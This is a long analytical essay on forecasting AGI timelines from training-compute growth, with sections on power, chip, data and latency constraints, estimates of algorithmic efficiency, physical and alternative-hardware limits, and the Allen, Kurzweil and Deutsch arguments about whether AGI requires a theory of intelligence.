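Epoch's 2024 study examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year to the end of the decade. It estimated the largest training run that each of four possible constraints would allow on its own. It counted chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia processor that performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers.

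| Constraint | What Epoch expected by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power, many sites linked | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

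Taking the constraints together, Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips.

Epoch's power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to be four times as efficient by the time of such a run, 8-bit arithmetic to save another factor of two, and training to last three times as long. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times as much power, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres were drawing about 20 gigawatts on average.

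A developer could get around the limit on one campus by spreading a training run over several. The sites would have to exchange updates after each batch of data. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, distance would delay each exchange by only about 110 milliseconds, leaving time for 240 million updates in 300 days. Epoch calculated that this would permit a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP, so distance wouldn't limit such a network. Bandwidth could, but laying more fibre costs little compared with the chips.

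The data estimate covers text, images and video that people have made. It leaves out synthetic data, which models generate for other models to learn from, because the evidence on it was mixed. The latency limit arises because a model has to pass data through its layers in order and can't start on the next batch until it has finished the last. Bigger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size a training run can't finish in nine months however many chips it uses.

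Epoch's later paper *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (November 2024) was less optimistic about latency. It put the latency wall at 2 × 10^31 FLOP and found that moving data between chips would start to limit runs beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Developers could get past both limits by using much larger batches, if training still works well at that size. If training compute grows fourfold a year from Grok 4's run, it will reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP between 2027 and 2028, making this the first technical limit that developers reach.

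The 2024 study was about what would be feasible. It left open whether anyone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for it.

### What has happened since

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* returned to the question in 2025 and again found that each bottleneck could probably be overcome, according to the *Epoch Impact Report 2025*. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030* and has an interest in the answer because it plans to spend heavily on data centres, but the conclusion matches what Epoch had published the year before.

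The nearest thing to a revision came in May 2026, when Josh You estimated in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that OpenAI was using only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power in each of the previous two years, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A lab can grow faster than the world's stock only by taking a larger share of it, and that share can't exceed 100 percent. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20 percent between them and kept quadrupling each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years.

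After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. In You's view, this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending grew 2.5 times a year from that base, it would reach about $16 trillion a year by 2030, or roughly 15 percent of what the world now produces. Spending, the constraint that the 2024 study set aside, will probably end the trend.

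Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has so far kept growing by about 70 percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, shows Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold as of November 2026, with Anthropic spending nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. In a sign of strain, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* showed in June that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Companies can borrow to cover such a gap, and an August analysis of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

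Growth in chip supply has also slowed. By Epoch AI's count, the computing capacity that manufacturers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. Epoch AI also found hints of a further slowdown, but they were too weak to distinguish from chance. Its older figure, a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, measures the total stock and includes the 2023 surge. The shortage lies mainly outside the processors themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies the bottlenecks of 2025 as advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked chips that feed them data. The 2024 study had named the same two. Demand still exceeds supply, and the price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in early 2026.

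Builders have found ways around the electricity grid. New power plants in the US were waiting about five years for a grid connection, according to the 2024 study, and new transmission lines take about ten. Yet the largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI managed this at its Colossus site in Memphis by relying on mobile generators, because the local grid couldn't supply enough power. It is less clear whether that works at ten or twenty times the size. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but gas plants need pipelines.

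The best evidence on the next few years is the list of sites under construction. Epoch AI tracks them using satellite images and permits, and found in June 2026 that the record for one site's computing capacity had been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. The largest site in mid-2026 was Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch expected nothing much bigger until the second half of 2027. It then expected the record to return to its trend, with a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, at 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion at 3.7 million by January 2028. More of these dates are likely to be delayed than brought forward.

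Assume, for illustration, that Meta gave all of Hyperion to one training run for 300 days and that the chips averaged 40 percent of their peak speed. The run would come to

3.7 × 10^6 chips × 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^28 FLOP,

about 150 times Grok 4's. Owners usually divide a site among many jobs, so the real figure may be far lower. But a run of that size needs only buildings that companies have already planned. After 2028 there are few specific plans to check, and any projection is an extrapolation.

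### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks progress will slow soon because of cost and other factors. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026".

Part of his case is that returns to scale were never good. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Companies have managed one such halving, he said, and a third would probably be out of reach.

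The size of that factor depends heavily on which scaling law one uses. A factor of a million means that error falls as compute to the power of −0.05, since 2^20 is about a million. In the law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, the avoidable part of the error falls much faster, as compute to the power of about −0.15, so halving it takes about 90 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, a millionfold increase takes ten years and a 90-fold increase takes a little over three. Ord's example uses the less favorable law, though he is right that returns diminish under both.

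His other reasons concern the newer ways of using compute. Since 2024 developers have put more of it into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for correct results, and into letting models work longer on each answer. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly where a computer can check the result, and that longer answers make each use more expensive. In early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave this view some support. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, they said they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two years, because it would soon use up the machines they had. A developer can quickly move existing compute to a method that uses very little of it, but can't repeat that move once the method uses most of what is available.

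*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion from hardware and data. It forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out, so that progress like that of the six years after ChatGPT will take another 20 to 25 years. This slowdown is about what one would expect if spending stopped growing, because compute would then grow 1.5 times a year instead of fourfold, which is 3.4 times slower on a logarithmic scale.

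*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* accepts poor returns and steady spending but disputes the conclusion drawn from them. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by three each year and better hardware multiplies it by 1.4, effective compute still grows tenfold about every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate, which is doubtful because researchers also need compute for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model that links algorithmic progress more closely to compute. It predicts that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete.

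Ord's prediction is still untested. Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic shows no slowdown through late 2026, but he didn't expect one by then.

### A projection from 2025

Five years of fourfold growth would multiply the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of Grok 4's run by 4^5 = 1,024, which gives

5 × 10^26 × 1,024 ≈ 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030.

This is more than double Epoch's 2024 forecast, because Grok 4 was already about three times above the trend line from Llama 3.1. At 40 percent of peak speed for 300 days, the run would use 25 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It would need about 11 GW even if chips became four times as efficient. That exceeds Epoch's limit for one campus but not its range for a network of sites.

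If spending on hardware stops growing and only the hardware improves, at 1.5 times a year, the time for each further factor of ten is

ln 10 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 5.7 years,

compared with 1.7 years at fourfold growth. The result is sensitive to the rate. You's figure for AI chips, an improvement of about 30 percent a year, would make it 8.8 years.

The table applies these rates to the largest single run. The middle cases assume that the trend holds until 2028, which is as far as the known building plans extend. The rate of 2.5 is the recent growth rate of chip supply.

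| Growth in training compute | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a year throughout | 3 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^29 | 5 × 10^32 |
| 4 times until 2028, then 2.5 times | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^31 |
| 4 times until 2028, then 1.5 times | 3 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^29 |
| 1.5 times from 2025 | 2 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^28 |

The second row is the most plausible on present evidence. In it, the labs' market share stops rising at about the time You expects, and the result for 2030 matches Epoch's old figure, though partly by luck. The growth in the top row can't continue to 2035 without an economy very different from today's, and sales since 2025 have already exceeded the bottom row. The third row is a little too low for the first years after spending levels off, because a company that buys the same value of chips every year still adds to its stock until the old ones wear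 out.

Under every assumption except the first, the choice between 2.5 and 1.5 after 2030 matters more than anything that happens before then. Those two rows differ by a factor of about 36 by 2035, and the difference depends almost entirely on whether AI revenue is enough to fund its expansion.

### Physical limits

Chips use far more energy than physics requires. Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit at *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 chip draws 700 watts and performs 2 × 10^15 operations a second, so each operation uses 3.5 × 10^-13 joules, about 100 million times the minimum for erasing one bit.

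Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap. They use CMOS, the standard technology of silicon transistors. One arithmetic step makes thousands of transistors switch, and each has to use much more energy than the Landauer minimum or heat would flip it at random. The wires between them must also be charged, and current leaks through transistors that are off. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu added up these losses in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) and estimated that CMOS could become about 200 times as efficient as the processors of the time. The figure is uncertain because it relies on guesses about how short the wires can get and how few transistors an operation needs.

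At the historical rate of 1.28 times a year, a 200-fold improvement would take about 21 years. Chips would then reach the limit in the mid-2040s, after the last year covered by any current road map. A 10 GW campus of chips at that limit, running for 300 days at 40 percent of peak, would perform about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Exceeding that would require more electricity, longer runs or a different kind of machine.

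### Other kinds of hardware

Neuromorphic chips are modeled on the brain. Their artificial neurons stay idle until a signal arrives, and memory sits next to them. Intel's Hala Point system, built in 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. It is very efficient on tasks where few neurons are active at a time, but today's networks suit ordinary chips better because most of their units are active at once. Nobody has reported using neuromorphic hardware to train a language model near the frontier.

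Optical communication is already in use in data centres, where light carries data between machines. Optical computing, which also does the arithmetic with light, is known but unproven. In 2025 the company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its optical processor had run standard image and language networks with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. Those networks were small by current standards. The processor also uses energy to convert signals between light and electronics, and it still needs electronic memory.

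Reversible computing could in principle go below Landauer's limit, because a computer can do any calculation without erasing its intermediate results, as Charles Bennett showed in 1973. Small test circuits already recover some of the energy from each step instead of turning all of it into heat. Reversible computing is therefore known but unproven, though it's much further from use than optical computing. The circuits save the most energy when they run slowly, so matching a fast chip would take many more of them, and buyers would have to spend more on chips to use less energy.

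Quantum computers exist, but their grade for this purpose is "not known". Google showed with its Willow chip in 2024 that adding more physical components could reduce errors instead of increasing them, which large machines will depend on. But no known algorithm would let a quantum computer train a large neural network faster than ordinary chips can. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer, 2023) points out that quantum computers will read and write data very slowly, so they are poorly suited to any task involving trillions of tokens. It also finds that the slowness of each operation would cancel out the modest speed-up available for general search problems. These limits support the hardware claim only if AGI requires quantum computing, which existing language models don't use.

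## Comparing need with supply, and counting better algorithms

Grok 4's training run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Cotra's estimates of what AGI might need go up to about 10^41 FLOP. More and better chips will close part of that gap. Most forecasts count on better algorithms for much of the rest, so the comparison depends on *g*, the gain in algorithmic efficiency that turns physical compute into effective compute. *g* can't be observed directly, and estimates of its growth range from almost nothing to sixtyfold a year.

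### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

On a graph of capability against training compute, models of different sizes built with the same recipe lie along a rising line. A better recipe shifts the line to the left, because developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If they need only a tenth as much, efficiency has risen tenfold, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, the amount the old recipe would have needed to match it. The recipe includes the training data, because better text also reduces the compute needed.

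Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, let each parameter and token count for more each year, and found the rate that best fitted the models' prediction errors. The compute needed to reach a fixed error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an improvement of about 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to 3.

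The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors calls that assumption clearly false and accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

A later estimate measures capability instead of prediction error. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale for 179 models, with funding from Google DeepMind. They assumed that a model's score *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

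*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *k* measures how much extra compute helps and *b* measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which comes in several sizes built to one recipe. Among the leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency improved by

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year.

Small changes in *k* change the result a lot because *k* is in the exponent. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a factor of 4 a year, the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

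The highest figures are for catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it drew a line through the models that had set a new record for the least compute used to reach that level. The median slope was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 60. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or about 240 million times.

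Catch-up rates are the wrong ones to use for AGI, because a developer who is catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for 3 percent of the training compute. The first AGI can't be made this way, because there is no existing AGI to distil.

### From growth rates to waiting times

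Genewein and colleagues combine efficiency with the hardware and investment trends by multiplying them:

1.5 (compute per dollar) × 2.5 (investment) × 3 (algorithms) = 11.25.

They round this down to a factor of 10 a year and warn that the uncertainties multiply too. With Ho and Denain's figure of 6 for algorithms, the product would be 22.5.

Two slower growth rates are useful for comparison. The first is about 4 times a year, which is roughly the rate if investment stops growing but hardware and algorithms keep improving (1.5 × 3 = 4.5), or if algorithms stop improving but hardware keeps improving and investment keeps growing (1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75). The second is 1.5 times a year, the rate if only hardware improves.

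The wait until effective compute reaches a need *R*, starting from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, is

ln(*R* ÷ (5 × 10^26)) ÷ ln(annual growth).

| Need *R*, in FLOP with 2025 methods | 10 times a year | 4 times a year | 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 3 years (2028) | 5 years (2030) | 19 years (2044) |
| 10^34 | 7 years (2032) | 12 years (2037) | 41 years (2066) |
| 10^41 | 14 years (2039) | 24 years (2049) | 81 years (2106) |

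Cotra's medians assume 2020 methods, so they need converting before they are compared with supply here. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2025, it rose by a factor of 3^5 = 243, and her medium-horizon median falls from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 10^32.

The length of the wait depends more on the growth rate than on most arguments about the brain. Raising *R* by a factor of ten adds one year to the wait in the column with the fastest growth and almost six in the column with the slowest. So someone who expects rapid growth can be badly wrong about *R* and still predict the right decade.

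Tenfold annual growth can't last 14 years, because investment would have to rise about 370,000-fold. More realistically, effective compute would grow tenfold a year until 2028, when the known building plans end, and fourfold a year after that. It would reach 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2028 and 2 × 10^36 in 2039, the last year of IEEE's chip tables.

Whether the hardware claim survives on this path depends on which of those years one chooses as the horizon. The 2028 figure is above the converted medians of only two of Cotra's six anchors, the lifetime and short-horizon ones, so the claim looks strong. The 2039 figure is above every converted median except that of the evolution anchor, so the claim looks weak. If algorithms had stopped improving in 2025 and spending levelled off in 2028, however, the largest run in 2039 would be only about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, which is again above only the lifetime and short-horizon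 medians. (The comparison is rough. It uses only the middle of each anchor's range, and Grok 4 has already passed the converted median of the lifetime anchor without being AGI.)

So most of the case against the hardware claim, over the longer horizon, comes from algorithmic progress that hasn't happened yet.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 estimate implies that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this progress came from by removing modern improvements from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain because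 their effects partly overlapped.

They found the missing gains when they varied the size of the models. After 2017, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, and its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, that advantage was a factor of 352. The better split between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,400, and the transformer and the better split account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, a tiny budget, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to a factor of 20, which is less than hardware gained in a decade.

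This contradicts Genewein and colleagues, who attribute efficiency gains largely to many small improvements that add up. It also makes extrapolation risky. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer on ever larger budgets, efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. The needs in the table are in FLOP with 2025 methods, so a growing lead over LSTMs, which developers have already abandoned, doesn't shorten the wait.

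*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows the problem with a deliberately extreme formula. The usual model makes capability the product of algorithm quality *A* and training compute *T*. The alternative is

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*.

If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Doubling *A* changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithm. Raising *T* to 100 lifts capability to 10,000. An analyst using the ordinary model would credit a factor of ten of this hundredfold gain to the added compute and the other factor of ten to new algorithms, although nobody had invented any.

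If real progress works like this, the three factors in the multiplication aren't independent, and a halt in spending would slow progress in algorithms too. The "4 times a year" column would then be too optimistic if investment levelled off. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also gives a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up, and might look for a different kind if compute stopped growing.

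The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the headline result extrapolates the measurements across about five orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch AI calls this heroic and thinks that better data explains much of the progress instead. In support of that view, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad knowledge test, so growth in compute can't explain the difference. The comparison suggests an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. A factor of 3 a year is therefore defensible for the next few years, but it is much harder to justify extending it to 2039 through a slowdown in spending.

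The most direct challenge to the hardware claim is that AI might speed up the search for algorithms. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that hardware limits would stop mattering if AI systems took over AI research and each improvement sped up the next. This loop would accelerate if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubled efficiency, and die out if it less than doubled efficiency. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. The scale effect makes acceleration less likely, because a new algorithm may need a larger training run before its benefits appear. The full loop also requires a system that can already do AI research, which is a large part of the way to AGI. Until then, only partial automation can help close the gap between the computing power needed and the supply.

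### Counting the same idea twice

A new idea can count as a gain in efficiency or as a separate requirement, but it shouldn't count as both. Suppose AGI needs 10^34 FLOP with present methods, and a better way of learning from experience would cut this to 10^31. Hardware and investment alone increase the available compute fourfold each year, so it reaches 10^31 FLOP in 7 years and 10^34 in 12. If researchers find the method in 5 years, the wait is 7 years, because they still have to assemble the compute. If they never find it, the wait is 12. A sceptic who says that AGI needs both 10^34 FLOP and the new method, and adds the 12-year and 5-year delays, gets 17 years, although the wait in this example is at most 12.

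Optimists can make the opposite mistake by counting breakthroughs twice. The historical rate of algorithmic improvement, a factor of 3 a year, includes the invention of the transformer, so anyone who projects it forward already assumes that ideas of that size will keep arriving and shouldn't add a bonus for a possible breakthrough. It is also wrong to project the full rate and then claim that AGI needs no new ideas.

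The hardware claim covers only methods that are in use or known but unproven, so *g* should strictly include the tuning, combining and enlarging of known methods and leave out inventions that nobody has made. No published estimate separates the two for future years. On Gundlach and colleagues' figures, tuning has contributed little, and the gains from enlarging known methods depend on more compute. A strict test is therefore more favorable to the hardware claim than the table is.

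None of this applies to the strong form of the concept claim, in which the missing idea is a real extra requirement.

### A sceptical calculation for 2043

The table is about training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders focused on the cost of running AGI and put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4 percent. They meant systems, already deployed at scale, that could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI at the time, so this wasn't an outsider's dismissal. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

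| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
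| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

The lowest figure is for running costs. They started from their high figure for the brain, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of it. They judged chips to be about 100,000 times less efficient than brains in cost and energy, and expected chips to improve by at most about 100 times within 15 years.

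Electricity alone makes this demanding. At peak speed, 10^20 FLOP/s takes 50,000 H100 chips, which draw 35 megawatts. At an illustrative 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs $1,750 an hour. Chips 100 times as efficient would cut that to $17.50, leaving only $7.50 of the $25 for the chips themselves.

Their hardware forecast is reasonable and fits the estimate that ordinary chips could become at most about 200 times as efficient. Their estimate of the brain's computing power is the weak point. With Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, half an H100 would be enough, and the electricity would cost less than 2 cents an hour. The low end of their range is 100,000 times Carlsmith's estimate, which is the same factor by which chips fall short.

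A different objection concerns the multiplication. Ten independent steps at 60 percent each have a joint chance of 0.6 percent, but if one common cause makes them all succeed or fail together, the chance is 60 percent. Multiplying is still correct for linked steps if each probability is fully adjusted for the success of the earlier ones. People tend to adjust too little, which makes the product too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that such a framework is "almost fated to produce low odds", but said that their figures were properly conditional. For example, they assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's does, and would also face a higher risk of war.

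Some of the probabilities still look low. Chip and power production gets only 46 percent, but AGI that runs for $25 an hour probably needs little compute, so the world wouldn't need vast numbers of new chips. Robots get 60 percent, even though cheap human-level AI engineers would be available to design them. But raising both to 85 percent lifts the result only to about 1 percent. Also raising the running-cost step to 80 percent, as a low estimate of the brain's computing power might justify, lifts it to about 5 percent.

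The paper's estimate is low more because of its definition than because of the correlations. AGI in the sense used here can exist without anyone building robots, expanding chip production or meeting a price of $25 an hour. If we keep only the paper's figures for the two software steps and the five possible derailments, the chance of AGI by 2043 is about 9 percent. The paper makes a serious case that AGI won't do most of the world's work by then, but a much weaker case that nobody will have built it.

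### How the forecast dates moved

Cotra's 2020 report compared her anchors with projected compute and put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 60 percent by 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that using newer trend data in models of this kind gives central dates around 2030.

The date moved mostly because of the growth rates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an analyst named Crox found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed only once every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years makes algorithms 16 times as efficient over a decade, while tripling efficiency every year makes them about 59,000 times as efficient. Her low rate was partly deliberate,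 because she reasoned that researchers improve fastest on whatever they can easily measure. That is still a fair concern about every estimate that relies on benchmarks.

Sarma and colleagues criticize the whole approach. They write that modest changes in the biological estimates can shift the forecast by decades, and that nobody has demonstrated that matching the brain's compute would lead to AGI. They add that the efficiency trend is hard to forecast because some gains come from techniques that companies keep secret. No independent group has systematically replicated Cotra's model or tested it for weaknesses. The same is true of Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which adds the feedback from AI helping with AI research and depends heavily on how quickly AI can replace researchers.

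The complaint about sensitivity is strongest when growth is slow. The ten-million-fold gap between Cotra's short and long horizons amounts to a difference of 7 years if growth is tenfold a year, and 40 years if it is 1.5-fold. The untested step to AGI is a problem at any growth rate, and for both sides, because nobody can say whether planned compute will be enough or fall short without a value for *R*.

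One response is to use a measurable benchmark instead of the brain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets the effective compute its forecasting model requires using the time horizons on coding tasks recorded by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its first target is an "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Researchers can check this benchmark against new AI models as they appear. Extending the forecast from coding to most cognitive work requires a further assumption, because programmers can test their code within minutes and many other professions have no comparable test.

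## Judging the argument that AGI must wait for a theory of intelligence

More and better chips are no help if nobody knows what to run on them. In the strong form of the concept claim, present methods fall short at any scale, and the usual defence of that view goes like this:

1. Nobody can state what general intelligence consists of.
2. Nobody can design what nobody can state.
3. Therefore AGI has to wait for a scientific discovery.

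The conclusion follows only if AGI has to be designed. The word "state" is also ambiguous, and it matters whether the missing statement is about what a general intelligence does or about how it works. Chess programmers could always state what their programs had to achieve, because the rules define checkmate, but nobody could write down how a grandmaster finds a good move.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) collects definitions of intelligence that range from skill at getting whatever one wants in life to the ability to learn anything. It also argues that neural networks can't become AGI at any scale, and that forecasts fail because forecasters misunderstand what intelligence requires. Disagreement over definitions doesn't support claims that strong, since biologists can edit genomes without ever having agreed on a definition of life.

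### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known version of the argument in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011, in reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by about 2045. *Existential risk from AI*, a set of notes that excerpts their essay, includes the central claim: "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition, we can't create the software" for such machines.

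They added that this understanding gets harder to reach as it advances, because researchers who go deeper into a natural system need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this effect the *complexity brake*. Their example, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), is that the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons.

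*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, by the research group AI Impacts, breaks the essay down into premises. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, and Allen and Greaves thought each of these unlikely by 2045. So they allowed in principle for AGI without brain science. They doubted it could be built from scratch by then because AI research seemed far from the goal, wasn't improving exponentially, and was subject to the same brake. AI Impacts objected that such qualitative claims are hard to evaluate. Knowing that progress is slow and the goal is far off isn't enough to determine whether the field will reach it by a given date.

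This argument has held up worse than any other part of the essay, because researchers have built systems with a great deal of cognitive ability without first understanding cognition. Neuroscience still has no agreed theory of cognition, yet Genewein and colleagues list AI work that includes a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The systems that did this work use little from neuroscience beyond the loose idea of a network of simple units. None of them is AGI, and 2045 is a long way off, so the essay's forecast may still come true.

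Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, and a blog post, *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), quotes both sides at length. His most interesting argument is that most of the brain's wiring must repeat a limited number of patterns, because the brain has around 100 trillion connections but the genome, by his count, contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for it. If he is right, the theory Allen and Greaves want can't be endlessly complicated.

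A short design can still be very hard to find. Ten million bytes is 80 million bits, which allows 2^80,000,000 designs, and knowing that a good one is among them doesn't help anyone find it. The genome also operates inside a living cell, whose chemistry supplies much that the DNA doesn't specify.

Kurzweil also compared technological progress to a gas, in which each particle moves unpredictably while the whole obeys precise laws. Physicists can derive those laws from the statistics of the particles, but nobody has derived a law of progress from the statistics of research projects. The comparison therefore shows only that such a law is possible.

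He was more convincing when he pointed out that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. But he still thought understanding was necessary. He planned to learn how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, and then borrow the methods. Cannon (2011) went further in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, arguing that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves's answer was that a scan shows the parts of a brain, but a simulation also has to reproduce how each part behaves. Copying a brain therefore takes some theory, though less than designing a mind.

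### Deutsch and the missing theory of creativity

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the missing theory belongs to philosophy rather than neuroscience. His 2012 essay, which the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, argues that AGI must be possible because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory to imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as one likes. Yet in Deutsch's view the field had made no progress in sixty years because it misunderstood creativity, the ability to produce new explanations. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by *conjecture and criticism*, in which people guess and then look for what is wrong with the guess. Nobody can yet explain how people come up with guesses worth criticising.

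Deutsch (2019) wrote in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that an AGI has "no specifiable functionality". He meant that no fixed test can determine whether its output is right for a given input, because an AGI has to be free to choose and revise its own aims. Developers would therefore have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which would rule out almost everything AI companies now do.

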